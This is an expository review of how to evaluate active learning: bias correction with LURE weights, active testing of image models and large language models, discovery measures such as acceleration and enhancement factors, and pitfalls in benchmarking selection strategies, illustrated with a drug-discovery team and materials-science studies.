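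They suggest adapting such strategies either by converting the ranking scores into probabilities or by picking at random a small fraction of the time and taking the top-ranked item otherwise. The second approach is easy but gives less information than one would expect from the number of labels. If the drug team picked at random 10% of the time, it would get about 40 random picks and 360 top-ranked ones. Each random pick would have a weight of about 10, and each top-ranked pick at most about 0.02. The estimate would depend almost entirely on the 40 random compounds, much as if the team had reserved them for testing.

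A team also has to know the probabilities, and records from past projects rarely include them. Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues tried to estimate the weights afterwards by comparing how densely the labelled recordings and the full collection fill each region of the classifier's feature space. Weights from logistic regression worked well for recordings chosen to be far apart but overestimated accuracy for recordings chosen by clustering, where two other methods did better. None of the three methods corrected the bias from uncertainty sampling, probably because it leaves out the recordings that the classifier is confident about, and reweighting the uncertain ones can't show how accurate the classifier is on the rest.

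The proof also treats the model as fixed, so it applies only to labels the model was not trained on. On the team's own training labels, LURE would remove the selection bias, but the measured error would still be too low.

Even a perfect correction recovers only the risk over the pool. If chemists keep designing new compounds, the next batch may not come from that pool. Farquhar and colleagues expect the correction to matter less in such cases, because the change in distribution is likely to be much larger than the selection bias.

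### Correcting the training loss

Selection bias affects training as well as testing. A model usually learns by minimising its average loss on the training labels. If a strategy picked those labels, the average gives too much weight to unusual items. An obvious idea is to train with LURE weights.

Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting the points helped with linear regression. A line fitted to a few weighted points was almost the same as the line fitted to the whole pool. But when they trained neural networks with about 80,000 parameters on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the weighted versions did about as well as the unweighted ones or slightly worse.

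They explain this by a second bias, from overfitting, that has the opposite sign. A flexible model fits its training labels better than it fits new data, which makes its training loss too low, while selecting difficult items makes the training loss too high. When the two biases are similar in size they partly cancel, so removing only the selection bias can leave a larger overall error. Their measurements fit this account. Overfitting bias was small compared with selection bias for linear regression, about equal to it for the digits, and much larger for the clothing.

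Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, using a type of neural network that favours simple functions when data are scarce. It overfitted less than one of the networks that Farquhar and colleagues had used, so the correction should have helped. But the correction made almost no difference in experiments on nine regression datasets. Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights reduce bias but make the trained model more variable, so the gain and the loss roughly offset each other. They also argue that the error from this variability always adds to the error from bias and can't cancel it.

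Their result counts against the cancellation theory but doesn't refute it, because the paper is inconsistent about whether selection bias or overfitting bias was larger in the new networks. Murray and colleagues also didn't test their own explanation directly. Both papers agree, however, that LURE gives an unbiased score for a fixed model on separate test data.

Few researchers use such corrections. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images and found that only two mentioned the bias and none dealt with it. Nair and Foppa report that materials scientists have not yet studied reweighting systematically.

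### Choosing test items on purpose

The ten-item example also shows that a biased strategy can be useful for testing. A randomly chosen item has a loss of either 0.1 or 1.0, both poor estimates of 0.28. An item picked by the strategy that favours hard items has a weighted loss of either 0.20 or 0.33. The standard deviation of a single estimate falls from 0.36 to 0.07.

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) developed this into a method for evaluating a finished model with fewer labels. The ideal strategy picks each item with probability proportional to its loss. In the example, the probability is 1.0/2.8 = 0.357 for a hard item and 0.1/2.8 = 0.036 for an easy one. Every weighted pick then gives exactly 0.28, so one label is enough.

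Nobody can do this in practice, because computing the loss requires the label. Kossen and colleagues therefore train a second model, called a *surrogate*, to predict how wrong the first one is likely to be. For squared error, the probability of picking an item with description $x$ is

$$q(x)\propto\big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2+\sigma^2(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction under test, $\mu(x)$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance that expresses the surrogate's uncertainty. Suppose the drug team's model predicts a strength of 6.0 for some compound, while the surrogate predicts 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. For another compound both models predict 6.0 and the surrogate's standard deviation is 0.3, so the expected squared error is 0.09. The team should be between five and six times as likely to test the first compound.

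Choosing items to label for testing differs from choosing them for training. Many active learning strategies avoid items with noisy labels because a model learns little from them, but noise contributes to the test error, so a test has to include it. Kossen and colleagues found that a popular strategy designed to ignore noise did worse for testing than one based on total uncertainty.

Active testing saved many labels when the surrogate was good. For networks trained on 50,000 or more images, it needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on two simpler image sets and about half as many on CIFAR-100. The surrogates in these tests were groups of networks trained on the same images as the model.

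Choosing test items with a poor surrogate can make the estimate worse than choosing them at random. Kossen and colleagues trained a network on 250 pictures of clothing and used its uncertainty to choose the test items. This did worse than random choice because the network was sometimes confident and wrong, so some of its worst mistakes had a very low chance of being selected. A random forest retrained on the test labels as they came in worked best. Although it was a much simpler model, it made different mistakes from the network, which helped to find the network's errors. The drug team, with a few hundred labels, is closer to this case than to the one with 50,000 images.

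### Active testing of language models

Kossen and colleagues recommend retraining the surrogate after each new label, which takes too much computation for large language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and did not update the surrogate after that. The surrogate makes one prediction for each item in the pool, and the method favours items where the surrogate's answer probabilities differ from those of the model under test. LURE then corrects for the bias this selection introduces.

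The experiments used the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, both with and without examples in the prompt. The four main tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, sentences as subjective or objective, financial news by sentiment, and forum posts as hateful or not. The pools held 2,200 to 10,000 items, and the label budgets ran from 1 to 400. The squared estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random testing, and 32% lower on average. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 32% reduction has about the same effect as increasing a random sample from 100 labels to 147.

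The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. The 7-billion-parameter model and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 both worked well as surrogates for the 70-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, active testing still did better in most cases but had no advantage in the most difficult setting.

Wrong labels caused one failure of active testing, on the film reviews with the 70-billion-parameter model as both surrogate and target. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews with the highest losses and found that 75% had the wrong label. Both models were confident in the correct answers for these mislabelled reviews, so the reviews were unlikely to be selected, but any that were selected combined a large loss with a large weight. Removing reviews with high losses fixed the problem. The drug team would face the same risk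 from a failed assay on a compound for which both models' predictions were confident, and it couldn't simply discard the result without knowing that the assay had failed.

To show how far a single run of active testing can be trusted, Berrada and colleagues estimate its error by repeatedly resampling the run's weighted losses. With 100 labels or more, their nominal 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value about 94% of the time in most runs. They acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee, because each pick depends on the earlier ones and resampling doesn't account for this.

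### Results from 2026

In all of these tasks, the model chooses from fixed classes. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues tried to extend the method to models that write out their answers. They used LURE with two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty, one based on its choice of words and one on the meaning of its answers. Neither version beat random testing on any of four benchmarks.

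They blame the weights. Sometimes the surrogate is sure of its answer to a question that the target model finds difficult. Such a question has a low chance of selection, but when it does come up its large weight can dominate the estimate. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced individual weights with groups. The surrogate answers every question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups according to how much the answers vary in meaning. It then picks questions at random within each group and computes

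$$\hat R=\sum_{h}\frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar\ell_h,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of questions in group $h$ and $\bar\ell_h$ is the average loss on the questions picked from it. This is also unbiased. Groups with more varied answers get more labels per question, but under the formula that Liu and colleagues use, at most about 1.7 times as many as the most consistent group. No single question can dominate.

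| Benchmark | Model under test | Labels with random testing | Labels with groups | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen 3 VL, 4 billion parameters | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The two label columns show how many labels each method needed for the same squared error. The savings are modest compared with the best results on images, but consistent. The GPT-5.4 result shows that the method works when a model is available only through a company's interface. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the results don't cover open-ended writing.

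*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) kept LURE but changed the task. The researchers turned each multiple-choice question in medicine or science into a true-or-false statement, built from the answer that the model ranked second, to make the model's uncertainty comparable across questions. Their best strategy reduced the estimation error by about 40% compared with random testing. But they tried nine strategies on the same three datasets, and only two beat random testing overall. Choosing items by the model's own uncertainty nearly doubled the error. Since they picked the best strategy after seeing the results, 40% is probably too optimistic for a new dataset.

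Cheap predictions can also improve the estimate itself. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use another model to guess the label of every item in the pool, and from these guesses they compute a rough loss $\tilde\ell_i$ for each item. They then apply LURE to the adjusted losses

$$\ell_i-\lambda\,(\tilde\ell_i-\tilde R),$$

where $\tilde R$ is the average rough loss over the pool and $\lambda$ controls the size of the adjustment. The adjustments add up to zero over the pool, so the average loss doesn't change. In the ten-item example, suppose the rough losses are 0.2 for the easy items and 0.9 for the hard ones, with an average of 0.34. With $\lambda=1$, the adjusted losses are 0.24 and 0.44. Their average is still 0.28, but their standard deviation is only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the original losses. Even random picks would now give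 a fairly precise estimate.

On four regression datasets and two image sets, this method generally had lower errors than random testing or LURE alone. The regression models had only 250 training labels each, close to the drug team's situation, although the test budget was 500. On both image sets, LURE alone did worse than random testing, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also derived confidence intervals that become accurate as the number of labels grows.

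These intervals can be far too narrow when the outcome is rare. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, compared several ways of estimating an average from chosen labels, including Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' method. One of their eight datasets had 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labeled, nominal 95% intervals for the fraud rate contained the true rate 92% of the time when the transactions to label were chosen at random, and 63%, 65% and 82% of the time for the three methods that used a model to choose them.

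Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the 39 frauds that their starting model rated as less than 1% likely. These were unlikely to be selected, and a run that missed them produced an estimate that was too low and an interval that was too narrow. A drug catalogue can have the same problem. If 30 of its 20,000 compounds were active, a random sample of 400 would contain 0.6 of them on average, and a model-guided strategy could easily miss any that the model wrongly rated inactive.

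## Average error and the number of useful finds

The drug team needs to find a few strong compounds, and it can do that without accurate predictions for all 20,000. With a fixed split, the reported error is usually an average over the test set, where most compounds are ordinary. If only 30 compounds in the catalogue are active, a random test set of 80 will contain none of them about 89% of the time, and the score then can't show whether the model would recognise an active compound.

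### Two models and six compounds

The most common measure of average error for numerical predictions is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. For $n$ test items with labels $y_i$ and predictions $\hat y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2}.$$

Suppose the team has two models, can afford to follow up two of these six compounds, and will choose the two with the highest predictions.

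| Compound | Measured strength | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

Model D has a lower average error than model C, with an RMSE of 0.61 against 0.85. But C's two highest predictions are for compounds 1 and 2, which are the strongest, while D's are for compounds 3 and 4. D predicts ordinary compounds almost perfectly but pulls its predictions for the strong ones down towards the middle. A random forest can easily do this, because each prediction is an average of training labels and can't exceed the highest of them.

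The problem would be even harder to see with a larger test set. If strong compounds make up 1% of the test set, and D underestimates each by 1.1 units but has an RMSE of 0.30 on the rest, its overall RMSE is 0.32.

Average error and ranking are still related, since a model with no error ranks everything correctly. The example shows only that a lower average error does not guarantee a better ranking.

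### Measures that count finds

Suppose a campaign is looking for targets, such as the strongest 10% of the pool. Borg, Muckley and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Performance of Machine Learning Models in Materials Discovery*, define two measures of its progress. *Discovery yield* is the share of all targets that the campaign has found by round $i$:

$$\mathrm{DY}(i)=\frac{t_i}{t_{\text{total}}},$$

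where $t_i$ is the number found so far and $t_{\text{total}}$ is the number in the pool. *Discovery probability* is the chance that round $i$ itself produces a target. Researchers estimate it by repeating the campaign $R$ times:

$$\mathrm{DP}(i)=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}F_{r,i},$$

where $F_{r,i}$ is 1 if round $i$ of repeat $r$ finds a target and 0 otherwise. When each round labels one item, $\mathrm{DP}(i)$ equals $t_{\text{total}}$ times the increase in average yield during that round. Yield can only rise, but discovery probability can fall, for instance when a campaign has used up the easy targets.

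Two other measures compare a guided campaign with random choice. Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, introduced them for experiments on catalysts. The *acceleration factor* fixes the goal and compares the number of labels each campaign needs to reach it. The *enhancement factor* fixes the number of labels, $n$, and compares the results:

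$$\mathrm{AF}=\frac{n_{\text{random}}}{n_{\text{guided}}},\qquad \mathrm{EF}(n)=\frac{s_{\text{guided}}(n)}{s_{\text{random}}(n)}.$$

Here $s$ is a measure of success, such as discovery yield. Values above 1 mean that guided selection did better than random choice.

With 30 active compounds among 20,000, random choice needs 20,001/31 ≈ 645 assays on average to find the first one. If a guided campaign finds one after 129 assays, its acceleration factor is 5. If it has found 12 of the 30 after 400 assays, its yield is 12/30 = 0.40. Random choice would average 0.6 finds in 400 assays, a yield of 0.02, so the enhancement factor is 20.

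Formulas differ between papers, so readers should check which one a paper uses. Borg and colleagues print the acceleration factor with the numerator and denominator swapped, although their own example, in which random choice takes ten rounds and guided selection takes five, gives a factor of 2. Nair and Foppa make the same swap, while Venetos, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Citrine Informatics*, describe the ratio correctly. *Agents for sequential learning using multiple-fidelity data* uses the same two names for differences instead of ratios.

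When $s$ is the best value found so far, the enhancement factor also depends on the measurement scale. On the drug team's logarithmic scale, a compound of strength 8 is ten times as strong as one of strength 7, but the ratio of the two numbers is only 1.14.

### A search for band gaps

Borg and colleagues used a retrospective simulation, a rerun of old data with the labels hidden at first, to test whether average error tracks the number of useful finds. Their data were 2,154 measured band gaps of inorganic compounds. A band gap is the energy needed to free an electron to carry current.

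They held out a random 10% of the materials for measuring error and divided the other 1,939 into ten equal groups in order of band gap. Each campaign searched for materials in one group and started with labels for 50 random materials outside it, because people usually want materials unlike the ones they already have. A campaign lasted 100 rounds, where the first supplied the starting labels and each later round added one more. After each round, they retrained a random forest and measured its error on the held-out materials. They repeated every campaign 100 times.

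They compared four selection strategies:

- *Expected value* picks the material whose predicted band gap is closest to the middle of the target range.
- *Expected improvement*, as they use the term, picks the material most likely to fall in the target range, given the prediction and its uncertainty.
- *Maximum uncertainty* picks the material with the least certain prediction.
- *Random search* ignores the model.

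Expected improvement found five targets 5.6 times faster than random search in the lowest group, 5.0 times faster in the highest, and 2.9 and 3.0 times faster in the two middle groups. In the lowest and highest groups, it found the first target only about twice as fast as random search, probably because the model's training data did not yet include any material from the target range. After 20 rounds, expected improvement had found about 7% of the highest group, or 13 to 14 of its 193 materials, while random search would have found two. Maximum uncertainty was the slowest of the three guided strategies and did worse than random search for most groups.

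Borg and colleagues estimated the random baseline at ten rounds per find instead of simulating it. This makes little difference, because with 193 targets among 1,889 candidates, the expected time to five finds is 48.7 rounds, and they used 50.

Held-out error did not track the number of targets found. In the search for the lowest band gaps, maximum uncertainty reduced the error most, but expected value and expected improvement found the most targets. Some campaigns found targets even though their models were hardly better than guessing the average on the held-out materials. In the search for the highest band gaps, however, expected value and expected improvement were best at both finding targets and reducing error. A team therefore can't judge whether a search is succeeding by whether the error is falling.

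The experiment doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant, because all the campaigns used the same type of model and differed in which labels they bought. A strategy that concentrates on one tenth of the materials gives the model less data about the rest. Testing whether a more accurate model finds more targets would require comparing different models under the same strategy.

Rohr and colleagues had already seen the same trade-off in four datasets, each with measured activities for 2,121 catalysts for producing oxygen from water. Strategies that favoured high predicted activity sped up the search for the top 1% of catalysts by a factor of up to about 20, but they gave the model a larger average error than random choice did at every budget. Selecting by uncertainty alone slowed the search and improved the average error only after 300 to more than 1,000 labels, depending on the dataset. The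 worst combinations of model and strategy were more than 20 times slower than random choice (acceleration factors below 0.05).

Borg and colleagues also ran their simulation on three properties of thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. Guided selection usually helped. In the search for the lowest thermal conductivities, however, only maximum uncertainty reached three or five finds sooner than random search. Cleaning the data to keep only samples recorded as bulk material cut the dataset from 618 samples to 274 and made expected improvement the best strategy for this property.

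### How the pool limits the result

Even a perfect campaign needs at least one label per find. If a share $p$ of the pool is good, random choice needs about $1/p$ labels per find, so the acceleration factor can't be much higher than $1/p$. Borg and colleagues' targets made up a tenth of the pool, so the limit was near 10, and expected improvement reached 5.6. Rohr and colleagues' factor of 20 doesn't show that their method is better, because the limit for their top 1% was nearly 100.

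This makes published factors hard to compare. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected acceleration factors from studies in which algorithms chose the experiments. The factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, but the studies had different goals and baselines.

When the enhancement factor is calculated from the best values found, it can't exceed the pool's best value divided by its median, because random choice starts, on average, from a typical item. Three studies of the same dataset, which records the toughness of barrel-shaped structures, found maximum factors of only 1.1 to 1.2. The largest factor in the review, 23, was calculated from the share of top catalysts found, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

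Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Machine-learned metrics for predicting the likelihood of success in materials discovery*, measured how the quality of the candidate pool affects a search. They defined pool quality as the fraction $p$ of candidates better than the best material in the training data. Using two large databases of calculated properties, they simulated campaigns with pools of varying quality and counted the rounds until the first improvement. The count depended strongly on pool quality and less on other factors, including model quality. Guided selection nearly always took fewer than the $1/p$ rounds expected from random choice, but with few good candidates it still took many rounds, and the number varied widely between repeats.

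An average over many campaigns can also be a result that single campaigns hardly ever produce. In one case studied by Kim and colleagues, the model found an improved material either in the first round or only after 21 to 46 rounds. They suspect that some poor materials closely resembled the good ones, so an unlucky early pick steered the model away from the region containing the good ones. Because a project team runs its campaign only once, it needs to know the spread as well as the mean.

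Random splits can also make improvements unrealistically easy to find. When Kim and colleagues divided a dataset at random into starting labels and a pool, the model found an improvement within five rounds in almost every trial, because the starting labels usually included a material similar to a better one in the pool. Real campaigns typically take dozens or hundreds of rounds. Kim and colleagues therefore grouped similar materials into clusters and kept some of the clusters with the best materials out of the starting labels.

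In a live project, nobody knows the quality of the pool in advance. Kim and colleagues propose estimating it from the model's predictions before the first experiment, which could help a team choose between two catalogues. Discovery yield is also hard to calculate in a live project, because its denominator is the number of good items in the whole pool. That number is known in a rerun of old data, but the drug team would have to estimate it, and even a random sample of 400 would contain too few active compounds for a useful estimate. The team can always report how many active compounds it found and how many assays it used.

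### Random choice as a baseline

Random choice is a weak baseline when a chemist would otherwise choose the experiments. Rohr and colleagues note that laboratories don't commonly choose experiments at random, and Nair and Foppa make the same objection to both comparison factors.

Mikami, Kamiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Post-ageing guided closed-loop discovery of multi-element alloy catalysts*, experimentally tested 382 catalysts chosen with a model and 393 chosen at random. After artificial ageing, 27.0% of the model-chosen catalysts and 1.3% of the random ones converted half of the exhaust gases at a temperature at least 5 °C lower than a palladium catalyst did. The hit rate with the model was about 20 times higher, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But random choice used all 19 available elements almost equally, while the model concentrated on palladium, rhodium and gallium.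 Palladium and rhodium are standard ingredients of exhaust catalysts, so a specialist would have favoured them from the start. The experiment doesn't show how much the model would have added to a specialist's choices.

Optimisation programs show a smaller advantage when compared with people. Adesiji and colleagues describe a test where 50 expert chemists and a program tried to raise the yield of the same chemical reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the program had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In a simpler task where only the temperature could be chosen, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the program needed ten, an acceleration factor of about 1.3. A team that can run only a few experiments might do better to rely on its chemists first.

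### Candidates near a threshold

Many projects use a model to decide which candidates deserve an expensive test, and they test every candidate predicted to pass a set threshold. A model with a small average error can still lead to many wasted tests, because even a small error can put a candidate close to the threshold on the wrong side of it.

In searches for new crystals, a crystal is considered stable if no combination of known materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Models predict how far each candidate's energy lies above or below the lowest energy of any such combination, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. Candidates predicted at or below zero are then labeled using density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. Nair and Foppa cite earlier work in which models predicted the energies of compounds accurately but were poor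 at separating stable compounds from unstable ones.

*CrystalJev* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 models that had published predictions on the Matbench Discovery benchmark by October 2026. One large group consists of potentials (models that calculate the forces between atoms) trained on data from the Materials Project database. Of the candidates that these potentials placed within 5 meV of the threshold, only 19% to 46% were stable, depending on the model.

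Much of the shortfall arises because 1.6 times as many candidates lay within 25 meV above the threshold as within 25 meV below it. Suppose 1,600 unstable candidates lie just above the threshold and 1,000 stable ones just below, and prediction errors put a fifth of each group on the wrong side. The shortlist gains 320 unstable candidates and loses 200 stable ones. Of its 1,120 entries, 29% are now unstable, and calculations on them will find no stable material, even though the errors were equally likely in both directions.

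Kang and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $E$ be the true distance from the threshold and suppose the number of candidates near it grows in proportion to $e^{\kappa E}$. If a model's errors follow a bell curve with mean $b$ and standard deviation $s$, then a candidate with predicted distance $t$ is stable with probability

$$P(\text{stable}\mid t)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\kappa s^2-t}{s}\right),$$

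where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The ratio of 1.6 gives $\kappa=\ln(1.6)/25\approx0.019$ per meV. For a model with no bias and an error spread of 10 meV, a candidate predicted exactly at the threshold has a 43% chance of being stable. With a spread of 30 meV, the chance is 29%. Across the 65 models, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured probabilities at the threshold.

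The same thing can happen in the drug project. If weak compounds greatly outnumber strong ones, more compounds lie just below a potency cut-off than just above it, and a shortlist of predicted passes will contain too many failures.

A probability is more useful than a pass or fail prediction because the team can compare it with the cost of a test. If a hit is worth 1 and an attempt costs $c$, a candidate is worth testing when its probability of success is at least $c$. The sum of the probabilities on the shortlist gives the expected number of hits. Kang and colleagues found that 200 random DFT labels were enough to convert a model's predictions into nearly optimal probabilities. A team that counted every candidate below the threshold as a future hit would get 24% to 93% of the hits it expected, depending on the model.

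Models with similar summary scores can still have such differences, even when the scores measure classification instead of average error. The benchmark ranks models by F1, which combines the share of shortlisted candidates that are stable with the share of stable candidates that make the shortlist. Two potentials had F1 scores within 0.01 of each other, yet one could produce a shortlist about nine times as long as the other's while keeping the expected share of false entries to 10%.

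Kang and colleagues then tested new candidates, recording their forecasts before they ran the calculations. Of 1,984 randomly chosen candidates, 113 (5.7%) were stable. Forecasts based on the old benchmark data were too high by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, a large error when the true share is so small. After they recalibrated on 595 labels from the new pool, the errors on another random sample were between −0.9 and 0.8 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

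They also tested the 100 candidates that one model ranked highest, and 98 were stable by the benchmark's definition. When they added more known materials to the comparison, only 52 remained stable. How meaningful a count of finds is depends on how a find is defined, and the result of 98 out of 100 mostly shows that the model's predictions matched the benchmark.

### When average error is the right measure

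Average error is the right measure when people will use a model's predictions across the whole population. For example, chemists on every project at a drug company might consult the same solubility model before making a compound. They will ask about ordinary compounds far more often than exceptional ones, and a wrong answer about either can lead to a bad decision. In basic research, Rohr and colleagues say, a study meant to explain how composition affects activity also needs good predictions for all the catalysts, including the poor ones. They found random choice generally suitable for collecting the training labels for such a model, and a random test set gives an unbiased estimate of its error.

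In *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025) recommend choosing a measure that suits how the model will be used. For discovery, they suggest including the quality of the ranking and of the top few candidates. For general property prediction, they suggest considering how errors affect decisions.

The range of the test data still matters for a general-purpose model. Alampara and colleagues point to ESOL, a standard solubility dataset whose values span more than 13 powers of ten. A model can get a high correlation on it by separating very soluble compounds from nearly insoluble ones, and still fail to distinguish compounds within the much narrower range that drug chemists work in. A company that wants a solubility model for its chemists should measure the model's error on compounds like the ones they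 make.

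## Comparing ways of choosing what to label

The drug team has to pick a selection strategy before it has results to compare, whether it cares about average error or the number of strong compounds it finds. It can't use a test set of any size to decide which strategy to pick.

### Every strategy needs its own labels

A team can score any number of models on the same 80 random compounds. Selection strategies differ from models because they determine which compounds get labelled. Two strategies that start from the same 40 compounds choose different second batches, which lead to different models and different rankings of the rest of the catalogue. The team can't know which compounds a strategy will select in round three until round two is over, so it can't measure those compounds in advance.

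Boley, Luong and colleagues (2023), in *From Prediction to Action*, work out what this costs. Comparing $K$ methods over $L$ repeats of $T$ rounds, with one label per round, takes

$$K\times L\times T$$

new labels, on top of any that the project already has. If each round labels a batch, the total is larger by a factor of the batch size. Suppose the drug team wants to compare four strategies, with ten repeats of each, and every run adds nine batches of 40 to a starting batch. That comes to 4 × 10 × 9 × 40 = 14,400 assays, or 36 times the team's budget.

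This is an upper limit, since different runs will sometimes select the same compound and the team would pay to measure it only once. But with enough strategies and repeats, the team would measure most of the catalogue and have few compounds left to select.

Active learning is supposed to save labels, but finding out which strategy saves the most on a new dataset requires labelling the examples that each strategy selects. Lüth and colleagues call this the "validation paradox". The team therefore has to choose a strategy based on how it performed on other datasets.

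### Replaying old campaigns

Most of that evidence comes from retrospective simulation. Researchers hide the labels of an already labeled dataset and run the usual loop of fitting, ranking and retraining, but the program looks up each batch's labels instead of waiting for an experiment. They can repeat the simulation with a different initial set of labeled examples as often as computing time allows.

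*Active Learning for Molecular Discovery* (2026) simulates a search for molecules in TMC-1, a cold cloud of gas in space. The pool has 1,434 candidate molecules, and 63 of them count as detections. The search starts with no labels and reveals the labels of five candidates per round. It chooses at random for the first two rounds and continues to do so until it has found at least one detection. After that, a simple classifier picks the five highest-scoring candidates, except that each place in the batch has a 10% chance of going to a random candidate. The score is the number of observations needed to find 32 of the 63 detections. Random choice would need 32 × 1,435/64 ≈ 718 on average.

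The study repeats this with 200 random seeds, which requires no telescope time. The repeats matter because the first ten candidates contain no detection in about 64% of runs, so how soon the classifier can start to help depends on luck.

Simulations can still take a lot of computing time. *GeneDisco* (2021), a benchmark of strategies for choosing genetic experiments in drug discovery, used more than 20,000 hours of processor time on four published datasets.

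A retrospective simulation needs complete labels, and a team that had them for its own catalogue would already know which compounds were strong. A team without them has to borrow someone else's finished dataset and hope that the strategy that works best there also works best on its own enzyme. The borrowed dataset is also unusual because it contains only items that someone once thought worth measuring.

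### Five pitfalls

Lüth and colleagues reviewed how researchers in image classification run such comparisons and found five common weaknesses:

- Most studies use balanced datasets from one field, typically CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where every class has the same number of images. Real classes are rarely so even.
- Most recent studies try only one starting budget, often several thousand labels.
- Few studies vary the batch size when labels are scarce. Theoretical papers tend to use the smallest batches possible and practical ones much larger batches.
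- Many studies neglect the settings of the model. Simply changing the learning rate might then give the same improvement as the new strategy.
- Few studies compare active learning with other ways to save labels, such as semi-supervised learning or self-supervised learning, in which a model first trains on unlabelled items.

Their own study was designed to avoid all five. It used five image datasets, three for developing the procedure and two as "roll-out" datasets, which served only to test whether the procedure worked on new data. The roll-out datasets were ISIC-2019, with pictures of skin lesions, and MIO-TCD, with pictures from traffic cameras. On most datasets, the starting budget and the batch size were both 5, 25 or 100 labels per class. The study compared random choice with four strategies:

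- *Core-Set* spreads the labels out to cover the pool.
- *Entropy* picks the items with the most evenly spread class probabilities.
- *BALD* picks items on which different versions of the model disagree.
- *BADGE* groups items by how each would change the model if its current guess were right, then picks items that are both uncertain and different from each other.

With better settings, models reached about 44% accuracy with 200 training labels, not counting the validation labels used for tuning, whereas models in an earlier study had needed 1,000. Better settings also let random choice beat the published results of several recent strategies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An earlier paper that reported a gain over random choice may therefore have measured the gain over a badly trained model.

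Guided selection helped most when some classes were rare, as expected, since a random batch contains few examples of them. It also failed less often with small starting budgets than earlier studies suggested, which Lüth and colleagues attribute to their tuned settings and smaller batches. BADGE did at least as well as random choice in every setting. On the traffic pictures, however, entropy did worse than random choice with ordinary training, and BALD did worse after self-supervised training, neither of which could have been predicted from the development datasets.

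The comparison with other methods also depended on the dataset. Semi-supervised learning improved results considerably only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the datasets researchers usually use to develop it, and took about 80 times as long to train. Self-supervised learning generally helped on all five datasets.

These findings make BADGE a sensible default for classifying images. They are less relevant to the drug project, because all the datasets consist of images and the study had only two roll-out datasets. *nnActive* (2025) has since applied the same principles to three-dimensional medical scans, but those still differ considerably from a table of compounds. Each result also came from only three runs, which is a serious weakness.

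### Three runs or fifty

The standard error of an average over three independent runs is 0.58 times the standard deviation of a single run, compared with 0.14 times for 50 runs. In *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) examined how this difference in precision affects published comparisons.

They ran margin sampling, an uncertainty strategy, 100 times on Splice, a dataset of gene sequences. On average over the 100 runs, it beat random choice. They then drew small groups of runs from the 100 and treated each group as if it were a published study. In some groups of three or five runs, margin sampling did worse than random choice, and in others it did far better. Groups of 50 all came close to the average of the 100. Part of that agreement is automatic, because each group of 50 contained half of all the runs, but this overlap does not explain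 why the small groups varied so much.

Werner and colleagues' full benchmark, CDALBench, runs every experiment 50 times and covers image, text and tabular data, plus two artificial datasets. To see what a smaller study would have found, they twice drew three of the 50 runs at random and ranked the strategies again. The table shows some of the average ranks on Splice, where 1 is best.

| Strategy | One draw of 3 runs | Another draw of 3 runs | All 50 runs |
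|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 11.0 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| TypiClust | 5.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| Random choice | 7.7 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

The ranking with all 50 runs includes one more strategy. TypiClust, which picks typical items from different clusters, beats random choice in one draw and loses to it in the other, while entropy does the opposite. Two research groups could therefore each have run three repeats in good faith and published contradictory results about these strategies.

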